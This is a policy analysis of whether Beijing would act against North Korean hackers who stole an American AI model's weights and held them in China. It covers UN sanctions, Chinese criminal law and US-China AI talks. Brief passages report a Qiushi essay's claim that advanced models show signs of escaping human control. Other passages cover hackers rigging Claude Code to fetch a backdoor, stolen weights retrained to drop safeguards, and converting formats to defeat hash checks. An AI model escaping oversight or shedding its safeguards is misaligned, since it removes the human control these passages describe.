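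Better-documented cases involve North Koreans using AI rather than stealing it from a developer. Google found that suspected North Korean hackers had broken into cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe and changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so that it downloaded a backdoor, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). The hackers changed files on the victims' systems and did not need access to Anthropic's.

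In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, another North Korean group, had set up tools for running AI models on its own computers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026). The tools, Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, can all work offline (The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026)). Anyone can load open-weight models into them, so the finding is not evidence that Kimsuky stole any weights. But a group that runs models offline could also use stolen weights without any AI company seeing its requests.

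North Korean operatives also have a possible route to model weights. They hold jobs at Western technology firms, and North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks on the industry (Collins, 2026, *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry*). They are known to take mostly money, including a record $2 billion in digital assets in 2025, $1.46 billion of it in one theft (Gerut, 2026, *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*).

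### A file instead of fertiliser

A model file's size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. DeepSeek-V3, which its Chinese developer published in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and stores most of them in one byte each, so the download is about 700 gigabytes. Transferring it would take about 93 minutes at one gigabit per second and under 16 hours at 100 megabits per second. A thief who slowed the transfer to 10 megabits per second to avoid notice would need six and a half days. Newer models can be larger, but a file five times the size would still take less than eight hours at one gigabit per second.

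The weights file would also fit on a portable disk. By comparison, the 10,000 tonnes of urea that DHID bought in 2013 would have filled 200,000 fifty-kilogram bags, and the payments left records at American banks.

Seizing stolen weights also differs from seizing goods or money because weights can be copied. If Chinese customs had stopped the urea, North Korean farms would have gone without it, and if a bank had frozen the payment, nobody could have spent the money. A thief who loses a disk of weights still has the model if another copy exists, and police cannot check that they have found every copy. Once a copy reaches Pyongyang, Chinese authorities can only make the model harder to use.

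They would still have some power to do that, because a large model needs expensive hardware. To run one at a useful speed, an operator normally loads all the weights into the memory of AI chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little for DeepSeek-V3. Eight of the later H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough. An operator can also compress the weights to about half their size, which reduces the memory needed but makes the model somewhat worse.

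Patrick reports in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* that North Korea has some banned Nvidia chips and has worked on AI for nearly 30 years. A government that steals $2 billion in a year could afford many servers, so importing them is probably harder than paying for them. Renting servers in China would avoid the need to import them.

### What would remain visible in China?

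If North Korean IT workers in China stole, stored or ran a model there, several Chinese companies and offices would have records of it.

| Trace in China | Who holds the record | Could an outsider pass on evidence without exposing a source? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented servers | Hosting and cloud companies | Usually, if the server's address appears in the victim's own logs |
| Network links | Chinese carriers, including China Unicom, which connects North Korea to the internet | Only the first step; following the data further may reveal surveillance |
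| Brokers | Banks, payment apps and cryptocurrency exchanges | Often for cryptocurrency, since many transfers are on public ledgers; less often for bank accounts |
| Computing hardware | Sellers, freight firms, customs and data centres | Often, if the manufacturer can supply serial numbers and sales records |
| Workers with false identities | Employers, landlords, police and border officers | Sometimes; a foreign employer can share job applications, but a local tip may identify the informant |

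Evidence from the victim is the safest to share. Security firms routinely publish the addresses of servers that hackers use, so giving one to Beijing reveals little. An American agency would risk much more by sharing an address it had learned by breaking into the server or from someone in Dandong.

The hosting company's logs are probably the most useful record, but China's Cybersecurity Law only requires network operators to keep logs for six months. In 2016, American investigators could still use DHID's emails and bank records from 2009, but server logs could be deleted during a delay like the one they faced when they made requests to China.

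Customer names are a weaker lead because North Koreans often use Chinese citizens' identities. Chinese providers must already check the identity of people who sign up for network access. A draft cybercrime law would extend real-name registration to network infrastructure, according to *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (Nie, 2026). A borrowed identity might pass that check too, but police could then question the person who lent it.

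Police would also have to recognise the file as the stolen weights. The developer could give them the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, without revealing the weights. But any change to the file changes the hash, so a thief could defeat the check by converting the weights to another format. Police would then need to run the model and compare its answers with the original's. Seizing the server would also give the Chinese authorities a copy of the model.

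### Do the UN resolutions cover weights?

The most obvious UN rule is the catch-all clause in Resolution 2270, which requires governments to stop the supply or transfer of any item they judge useful to North Korea's weapons programmes. Its best-known uses involve goods. In 2020, for example, the United States published a list of missile-related items that fall below normal export-control thresholds. The Wisconsin Project's *DPRK Advisory* (2020) says the list would help countries apply the clause.

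A government could reasonably treat weights as an "item". Other parts of the sanctions cover technology as well as goods, and in 2020 the UN Panel of Experts was investigating how North Korea acquired technology without importing anything. The Panel warned in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020) that North Koreans on the editorial teams of scientific journals might gain access to research through that work. If scientific papers can convey technology, so can a model that writes code and solves engineering problems.

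Chinese officials would still have to decide that the model could contribute to North Korea's weapons. A second clause in Resolution 2270 might fit better, since it covers items that could directly contribute to the operational capabilities of North Korea's armed forces. Military hackers using a stolen model would be a fairly direct example of such a contribution. But that clause also depends on the government's judgement, so Beijing could decline to apply either clause.

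It is less clear whether these clauses cover theft, because someone who breaks into a Californian company's network takes the file and nobody supplies it. But governments must also stop transfers "through their territories", as a notice from Pakistan's export-control office puts it (SECDIV, 2024). If the thief stored the weights on a server in Shenyang and then sent them to Pyongyang, China would arguably have to stop the transfer to Pyongyang, whoever carried it out. It would have no such duty if the file went straight from California to Pyongyang, or through Russia. The clauses would apply much more clearly to a Chinese engineer who knowingly forwarded the file, because the engineer would be supplying it.

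The limits on scientific cooperation apply only to help that North Korea gets from others. UN Security Council Resolution 2321 (2016) tells governments to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people whom North Korea officially sponsors, apart from medical exchanges. Work in nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing needs the approval of the UN sanctions committee. In other fields, which would include most AI research, a government can allow a project if it decides the project will not contribute to nuclear or missile programmes and notifies the committee in advance. If a Chinese university helped a North Korean institute adapt a stolen model without that notice, China would be in breach. Resolution 2270 also restricts training in advanced computer simulation and related computer science that could help those programmes.

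The asset freeze is a stronger basis for action against the thieves themselves. The UN has listed the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence agency that runs much of North Korea's hacking, and the freeze covers intangible assets that could be used to obtain money, goods or services. A stolen model on a Chinese server fits that description well, and China would have to freeze it if the Bureau controls it. Chinese companies also could not provide further resources to the Bureau, which plausibly includes renting it a server. The Panel similarly described cyberattacks led mostly by the Bureau as sanctions violations. However, it would be difficult to prove who controlled the server account.

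Beijing could also act without deciding how the law classifies model weights. UN Security Council *Resolution 2397* (2017) bans supplying North Korea with any goods under customs codes 84 and 85, which it calls "industrial machinery" but which include computers and disk drives. A customs officer in Dandong could therefore stop a disk bound for Sinuiju more easily on the basis of the hardware than of the file on it. Resolution 2321 also counts travellers' luggage as cargo for inspections.

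The same applies to the people and their premises. The UN's 2019 deadline for sending workers home covered any North Korean earning income abroad. Hackers on a government salary might not count as earning income in China, but Resolution 2270 requires governments to expel foreigners they determine are working for a listed body. According to the Panel, some of the IT workers under its investigation had been sent by the Munitions Industry Department, another listed body. Resolution 2321 allows North Korea to use property it owns or leases abroad only for diplomatic or consular work, so a hacking office in a flat rented by the North Korean state would violate the resolution regardless of what was on its computers.

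In Resolution 2321, the UN Security Council told its North Korea sanctions committee to update a list of dual-use items every 12 months, so the committee could in principle add model weights. But the committee decides by consensus, and China and Russia are both members, so either could block the addition.

### What could Chinese prosecutors charge?

Chinese criminal law covers the theft itself more clearly than the UN resolutions do. In 1997, Article 285 of the Criminal Law punished intrusion into computer systems that dealt with state affairs, defence, or advanced science and technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Intelligence-Related Legal Documents*. The article now also punishes illegally obtaining data from other systems, with up to seven years in prison in serious cases, and companies can be criminally liable (King & Wood Mallesons).

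The threshold for prosecution is low. Guidelines from China's Supreme Court and Supreme Procuratorate (2011) make it a crime to take more than ten sets of login details for financial services, or to cause economic losses of 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. Stealing a model that cost millions of dollars to train should easily meet the threshold.

Prosecutors could also charge theft of a trade secret under Article 219 of the Criminal Law. The article covers theft by "electronic intrusion" and carries up to ten years in prison in especially serious cases, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China's National People's Congress Releases Translation of Criminal Law Including IP Provisions*. Unauthorised access to a computer system counts as theft under the article, according to Mayer Brown's *Intellectual Property Crimes Under China's Latest Criminal Law* (2022). A loss of more than 3 million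 yuan makes a case especially serious, according to Long, Liu and Jin (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*.

When a thief has taken a secret but not yet used it, Chinese courts can measure the loss by what a reasonable licence would have cost. They could therefore find a loss even though the developer still had its own copy, which the defence might argue meant it had lost nothing. Model weights probably count as a trade secret, though that is less certain. Draft regulations translated by the National Law Review list algorithms, data and computer programs as examples, as long as the information has commercial value and its owner has kept it confidential. A closed model's weights would meet those conditions, unlike open weights, which are already public.

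Article 219-1 covers stealing, buying or providing trade secrets for a foreign organisation or person. In the translation published by the National Law Review, the basic offence requires no minimum loss. The article would fit a Chinese broker who bought weights from a hacker or an employee and passed them to North Korea. Courts have used it, and Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner describe what they believe was its first case in Shanghai.

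Chinese companies that helped without handling the stolen weights could face a lesser charge. Article 287-2 sets a maximum of three years in prison for providing hosting, storage or payment services to a customer while knowing that the customer is using the internet to commit crimes. Knowledge is usually the difficult part to prove, but a 2019 judicial interpretation, which the University of Hong Kong (2021) lists among China's network-security rules, lets courts infer it if a provider carries on after a regulator's warning or if prices are clearly abnormal. Foreign evidence too weak for an arrest could therefore still matter. If officials used it to warn a hosting company and the company kept serving the customer, prosecutors would have a much better case.

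Chinese courts normally need some connection with China, and they have jurisdiction if any part of the crime or its result takes place there. They could try a hacker who worked from Shenyang or stored the stolen data on a Chinese server. They almost certainly could not try a hacker in Pyongyang who attacked an American company without using anything in China. North Korean diplomats would have immunity, so China could expel them but not try them.

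These offences give Beijing a much better legal basis than the DHID case did. The American charges against DHID depended on US sanctions, which China does not recognise, whereas breaking into a company's computers is a crime in both countries. There would also be a private victim, the American developer, which could complain to Chinese police directly as the owner of a trade secret, without asking them to enforce an American sanction. Long and colleagues note that many owners of trade secrets already turn to the police because the police are better at collecting evidence. But the developer would have to explain how the thief got in, and might not want Chinese officials to know.

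### Export controls and AI rules

China's Export Control Law could apply if someone in China sent the weights on to North Korea. It covers technology and data as well as goods, and exporters need a licence even for unlisted items if they know, or should know, that the items could help build weapons of mass destruction. The law is poorly suited to prosecuting the original theft, but prosecutors could use it against a Chinese company that forwarded the weights if they showed that the company understood how North Korea might use the model.

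China's AI rules would add little. A comprehensive AI law was on the legislature's work plan for 2026, but no official draft had appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* explains that amendments effective 1 January 2026 added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article promotes AI research and safety supervision but sets no detailed duties for companies. The amendments also extended the law's reach over conduct abroad, but to protect networks in China, which would not help an American victim. China's rules on generative AI mainly govern services offered to the Chinese public, so they would not cover a hacking team that used a stolen model privately.

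The draft cybercrime law could make more difference, because it would require better records and includes measures on cross-border crime. The Ministry of Public Security asked for comments on the 68-article draft by 2 March 2026, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*. The draft is not known to have become law, and NPC Observer's bill-tracking page, *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, lists it as planned.

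CMS also writes that China acceded to the UN Convention against Cybercrime in October 2025. The convention only opened for signature that month, so China has probably signed it but not yet ratified it. Once in force, it would give members a channel for sharing electronic evidence, including server logs. The United States was not among the first countries to sign, so American investigators would still depend on the 2000 legal assistance agreement, which produced nothing in the DHID case.

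## Would Beijing have reason to act over stolen weights?

Chinese police could charge a hacker or a broker under China's own criminal law, so action over stolen weights would depend mainly on whether Beijing wanted it. Several of the reasons Beijing may have had for acting against DHID would be absent. North Korea's last known nuclear test was in September 2017, Beijing and Pyongyang get on better than they did in 2016, and a small company that rents out servers doesn't put a large bank's access to dollars at risk. But Chinese leaders now talk about keeping AI under human control, and in September 2026 they agreed with Washington to discuss its risks.

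### What could Beijing lose by doing nothing?

DHID and its front companies held accounts at Chinese banks that needed correspondent accounts at American banks, and Washington could threaten to cut off that access. A broker in Shenyang would probably pay for a server in yuan, through a transfer between Chinese accounts that involved no American bank. The US Treasury could sanction the broker and the hosting company, but sanctions would have little effect on a local hosting company with no foreign customers.

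A large cloud company with customers abroad would be more exposed to American pressure. If American officials warned it that its machines held stolen weights, it would probably close the customer's account without admitting anything, much as China's big banks turned North Koreans away in 2016 and 2017. By then, the customer might have copied the weights elsewhere.

Washington could also use advanced chips as leverage, but it already withholds many of them. In September 2026 even the chips it had licensed were not reaching China, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Washington tightened the limits again just before the two countries' leaders met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). If Chinese officials expect restrictions whatever they do, they have little reason to make arrests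 in the hope of avoiding them.

Offering to loosen chip controls might work better than a threat. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) lists looser controls among Xi Jinping's top requests in September. But the United States kept chip controls out of its proposal for AI incident alerts, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), and loosening them would be a large concession in return for one arrest.

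Sanctions on Chinese AI developers would hurt more, but they could easily backfire. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington penalises the developers for allegedly copying American models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In May, the ministry had already ordered Chinese firms to ignore American sanctions on five oil refiners. None of these threats is comparable to a large bank losing access to dollars.

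### What have the two governments agreed?

The two governments have come closest to discussing stolen weights in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). That wording doesn't cover North Korea's hackers, who work for a state. It would cover a private Chinese broker who helped them, but Bessent was describing a plan, and the May talks produced no signed agreement. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that there would be an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. The official Chinese announcement gave no details of what it would cover, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

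In September Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains two commitments on AI. The countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House used almost the same words but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

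Neither text mentions theft or defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. American officials could reasonably report the theft of a leading model as a national-security incident. But the texts do not require the government receiving the message to search a building, question a suspect or even reply.

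For some time after the summit, the channel may not have been working. On 3 October the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Comparing tests would help developers find dangerous abilities in a model but would not protect its weights from theft.

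Iran is the only third country named in the eight points of the Xinhua list. The two leaders agreed that it should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The list does not mention North Korea, which already has them. The leaders may have discussed North Korea in private, but they published no common position that could support an American request about North Korean hackers.

The list's item on drugs is more encouraging. Chinese and American police had recently worked together on several cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had arrested dozens of suspects in the two countries. The two police forces can therefore cooperate while their governments quarrel over technology. As with hacking, China could treat the suspects as criminals under its own law without enforcing an American sanction. But as far as the list shows, these cases did not require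 Beijing to act against people working for a friendly government.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In any case, an understanding about military decisions would not require China to recover a stolen model.

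The United States is also an obstacle to a shared rule. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the same trip that Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September Trump had written, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). If a theft passed through China, the department would need Chinese help.

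### What do Chinese leaders say they fear?

Xi said beside Trump at the White House in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, the two sides can also jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had earlier said that the countries should "check brakes before setting off".

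The bluntest warning appeared in November in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI internationally, says the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly, they might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website published a shorter version of the warning on 27 November.

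Stolen weights would fit these fears. The developer could not monitor the copy or switch it off, and North Korean operators could retrain it to drop its safeguards. The Qiushi essay also describes attacks in 2026, traced to more than one country, in which criminals used AI to break into water and electricity systems in several cities. It concludes that no country can handle such dangers alone. An American official looking for common ground could cite much of this to Beijing.

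However, the essay does not mention stolen models or North Korea, and its proposals weigh against a joint police case. It proposes that countries first build trust in less sensitive areas such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A theft from an American company by a neighbour's intelligence service would be far more sensitive. The essay also criticises unnamed countries that impose repeated export controls and put their own security above that of others. Chinese officials could cite that criticism to refuse an American request as easily as they could cite the warning about human control to accept it.

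Chinese officials have also been selective about which warnings they accept. In September the Foreign Ministry dismissed calls to slow work on the most advanced models and objected to "fearmongering", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Yet Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that worry American researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But planning for a Chinese model escaping control is very different from helping an American company whose model was stolen.

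North Korean hackers could pose a more immediate danger to China by using the model against Chinese targets, or by attacking other countries from Chinese servers and leaving China to take the blame. Public embarrassment alone would probably not make Beijing act. MSMT has already published evidence of North Korean hackers and IT workers in China, and there are so many of them that Beijing seems willing to tolerate the publicity.

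### Why would China protect an American company?

American officials would be asking China to protect a lead they openly intend to keep. Bessent has called that lead "of utmost importance" (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A Chinese official could fairly ask why a loss for the American side should concern China.

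The request would also come from a government that accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing so on an industrial scale, according to Stan (2026) in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The agencies were describing distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The developer queries the other model but never obtains its weights.

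On 9 September, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and that China's progress came from its own strength in science, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The same day, the Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua, the ministry said that distillation was a common, neutral technique that American companies also used, and that some had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It said Washington was politicising a normal commercial matter to keep a monopoly on computing power and data.

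That defence would not cover the theft of weights. The ministry defends distillation as normal business practice, which breaking into a company's network is not. Beijing could therefore condemn a weight theft without conceding anything about distillation, and might even welcome the chance to show that it distinguishes between the two. The quarrel also did not stop Xi from agreeing to the AI dialogue about two weeks later.

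An inquiry would still be politically risky. If the police traced the file and found that the broker had also sold a copy to a Chinese developer, they would confirm a suspicion that Beijing had just called groundless. The servers might also contain advanced American chips that had entered China in violation of US export controls. Chinese officials would want to be fairly certain what an investigation would find before opening one, and even more certain before sharing the results.

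Beijing might also want the weights for itself. Chinese developers could study them to learn how the model worked, or run the model and train their own on its answers without limits or monitoring. This gives Chinese authorities a reason to seize the server, but also to do it quietly and keep what they find.

American officials would see that danger too. When they described DHID's bank accounts to Beijing in 2016, they revealed little that China could use against the United States. If they told Beijing which server in Shenyang held the weights of a leading American model, China, America's main rival in AI, could take a copy. Washington might decide that a copy in Pyongyang, where computing power is scarce, was less harmful than a second copy in Beijing. It would then not approach Beijing privately, as it did before the DHID inquiry.

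Beijing's relations with Pyongyang give it another reason for caution. Xi did not mention nuclear weapons when he visited North Korea in June 2026, so he is unlikely to start a quarrel over stolen weights. If Chinese police arrested anyone, it would probably be a Chinese broker, because that would offend Pyongyang less than arresting a North Korean intelligence officer.

Other countries friendly to China might also object if it acted over stolen weights. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reports. Pakistan was apparently criticising American chip controls rather than defending theft. But China has presented itself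 to poorer countries as the power that shares AI, and it would not want them to see it protecting an American company's secrets.

### What would North Korea have that it could not download?

North Korea can already download strong Chinese models without stealing anything. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best American commercial models and further behind the models American developers keep for their own use.

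If North Korea stole the weights of a model already on sale, its advantage over anyone using free open-weight models would last some months, assuming open-weight developers keep up their present pace. Chinese authorities took about sixteen months after announcing the DHID inquiry to make any substantial statement about it. After a similar delay, a Chinese company would probably have published a model at least as good as the stolen one, and Beijing could say the matter no longer deserved attention.

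A few months' advantage could still be very valuable to hackers. If their model finds software flaws slightly better than the defenders' tools do, they can do damage before anyone repairs the flaws. The theft of an unreleased model would be more serious, since the advantage would last longer and defenders would have had no chance to test their systems against it. American officials could also more easily argue that such a model was different in kind from anything available for download.

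Chinese developers argue that publishing weights improves security because defenders can inspect and adapt the models, according to The Straits Times. A recent incident at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, supports their argument. Clément Delangue, who runs the company, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his staff from using them to defend against an attack, so the staff used an open Chinese model instead.

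The Qiushi essay acknowledges that easy access can do harm, describing how criminals use open-source tools to produce fake content in bulk. But it also lists open-source sharing among the areas where great-power rivalry has held back cooperation, which suggests that the Party still wants more sharing.

If Chinese officials decided under Resolution 2270 that a stolen American model could help North Korea's weapons programmes, other governments would ask why the same did not apply to a Chinese model that was only a few months behind and available to anyone. Chinese developers might then face pressure to stop publishing their best models.

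Beijing could avoid the problem by objecting to the break-in rather than to what the model can do. A charge of illegally obtaining computer data does not require prosecutors to show that the data are dangerous or better than what is freely available. If China acted at all, it would therefore most likely treat the case as ordinary computer crime and not invoke the UN resolutions.

### A broker in Shenyang

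Suppose North Korean hackers steal the weights of a commercial model from a Californian developer. American investigators learn from the developer's logs that the file went to rented servers in Shenyang. They trace cryptocurrency payments to a Chinese broker who rented the servers. American officials then fly to Beijing and privately hand over the servers' addresses, the broker's name and a code that identifies the file.

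| | DHID in 2016 | The Shenyang broker |
|---|---|---|
| Private American evidence | Allegations against a named company | A named person, server addresses and payments |
| Offence under Chinese law | Unclear; police mentioned only "economic crimes" | Clear, if police can show that the broker knew of the theft |
| UN rules | KKBC on the UN list only from March 2016 | Arguable; stronger if the broker served a listed body |
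| Risk to Chinese banks | High | Low |
| Latest nuclear test | September 2016 | September 2017 |
| Beijing's relations with Pyongyang | Strained | Close |
| Value of the evidence to China | Little beyond the case itself | A possible copy of a leading model |
| Time before the main asset could move | Days for money, weeks for goods | Hours |

Chinese officials would probably accept the file, say that China opposes all hacking and ask for more evidence. Police might then visit the hosting company, copy the servers and take them offline. They might also warn or detain the broker. A public notice like the one about DHID is less likely, because it would reveal that stolen American weights had been in China and raise the question of who has them now.

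The cryptocurrency brokers of 2023 and 2024 are a better guide to the Shenyang case than DHID. They too were individuals whose details foreign governments had privately given Beijing, and China's relations with Pyongyang were less strained than in 2016. Sharing those details had no visible result. The Shenyang case would give Chinese police a clearer crime and a stronger reason to look at the evidence, so some quiet action seems more likely than it was for the brokers, but a public prosecution seems no more likely.

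Timing could slightly improve the odds that Beijing acts. American officials took their DHID evidence to Beijing shortly before Obama met Xi in Hangzhou. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times. Before such a meeting, arresting one obscure broker would be an easy way for Beijing to show goodwill, especially if it hoped for concessions on chips. The case might then go no further than the arrest, as seems to have happened with most of DHID's executives.

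Even a quick response would probably not contain the theft, because the hackers could have copied the file elsewhere long before the officials arranged their meeting. Chinese police could shut down the servers, which matters if North Korea was using them to run the model, and find out who else had connected to them. But the Americans could not check that the police had deleted their own copy.

Beijing's answer would be most likely to change if the same hackers had also attacked a Chinese target. If the servers held files from a Chinese bank, an arms maker or an AI developer such as DeepSeek, the police would have a Chinese victim and could no longer treat the case as a favour to Washington. Chinese authorities reportedly detained a North Korean IT specialist in Shenyang in 2025 over drone secrets stolen in China. American officials would therefore do well to look for Chinese victims before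 they travelled. If they found one, they could expect arrests and perhaps a trial, though Beijing would still have strong reason to keep the American weights.
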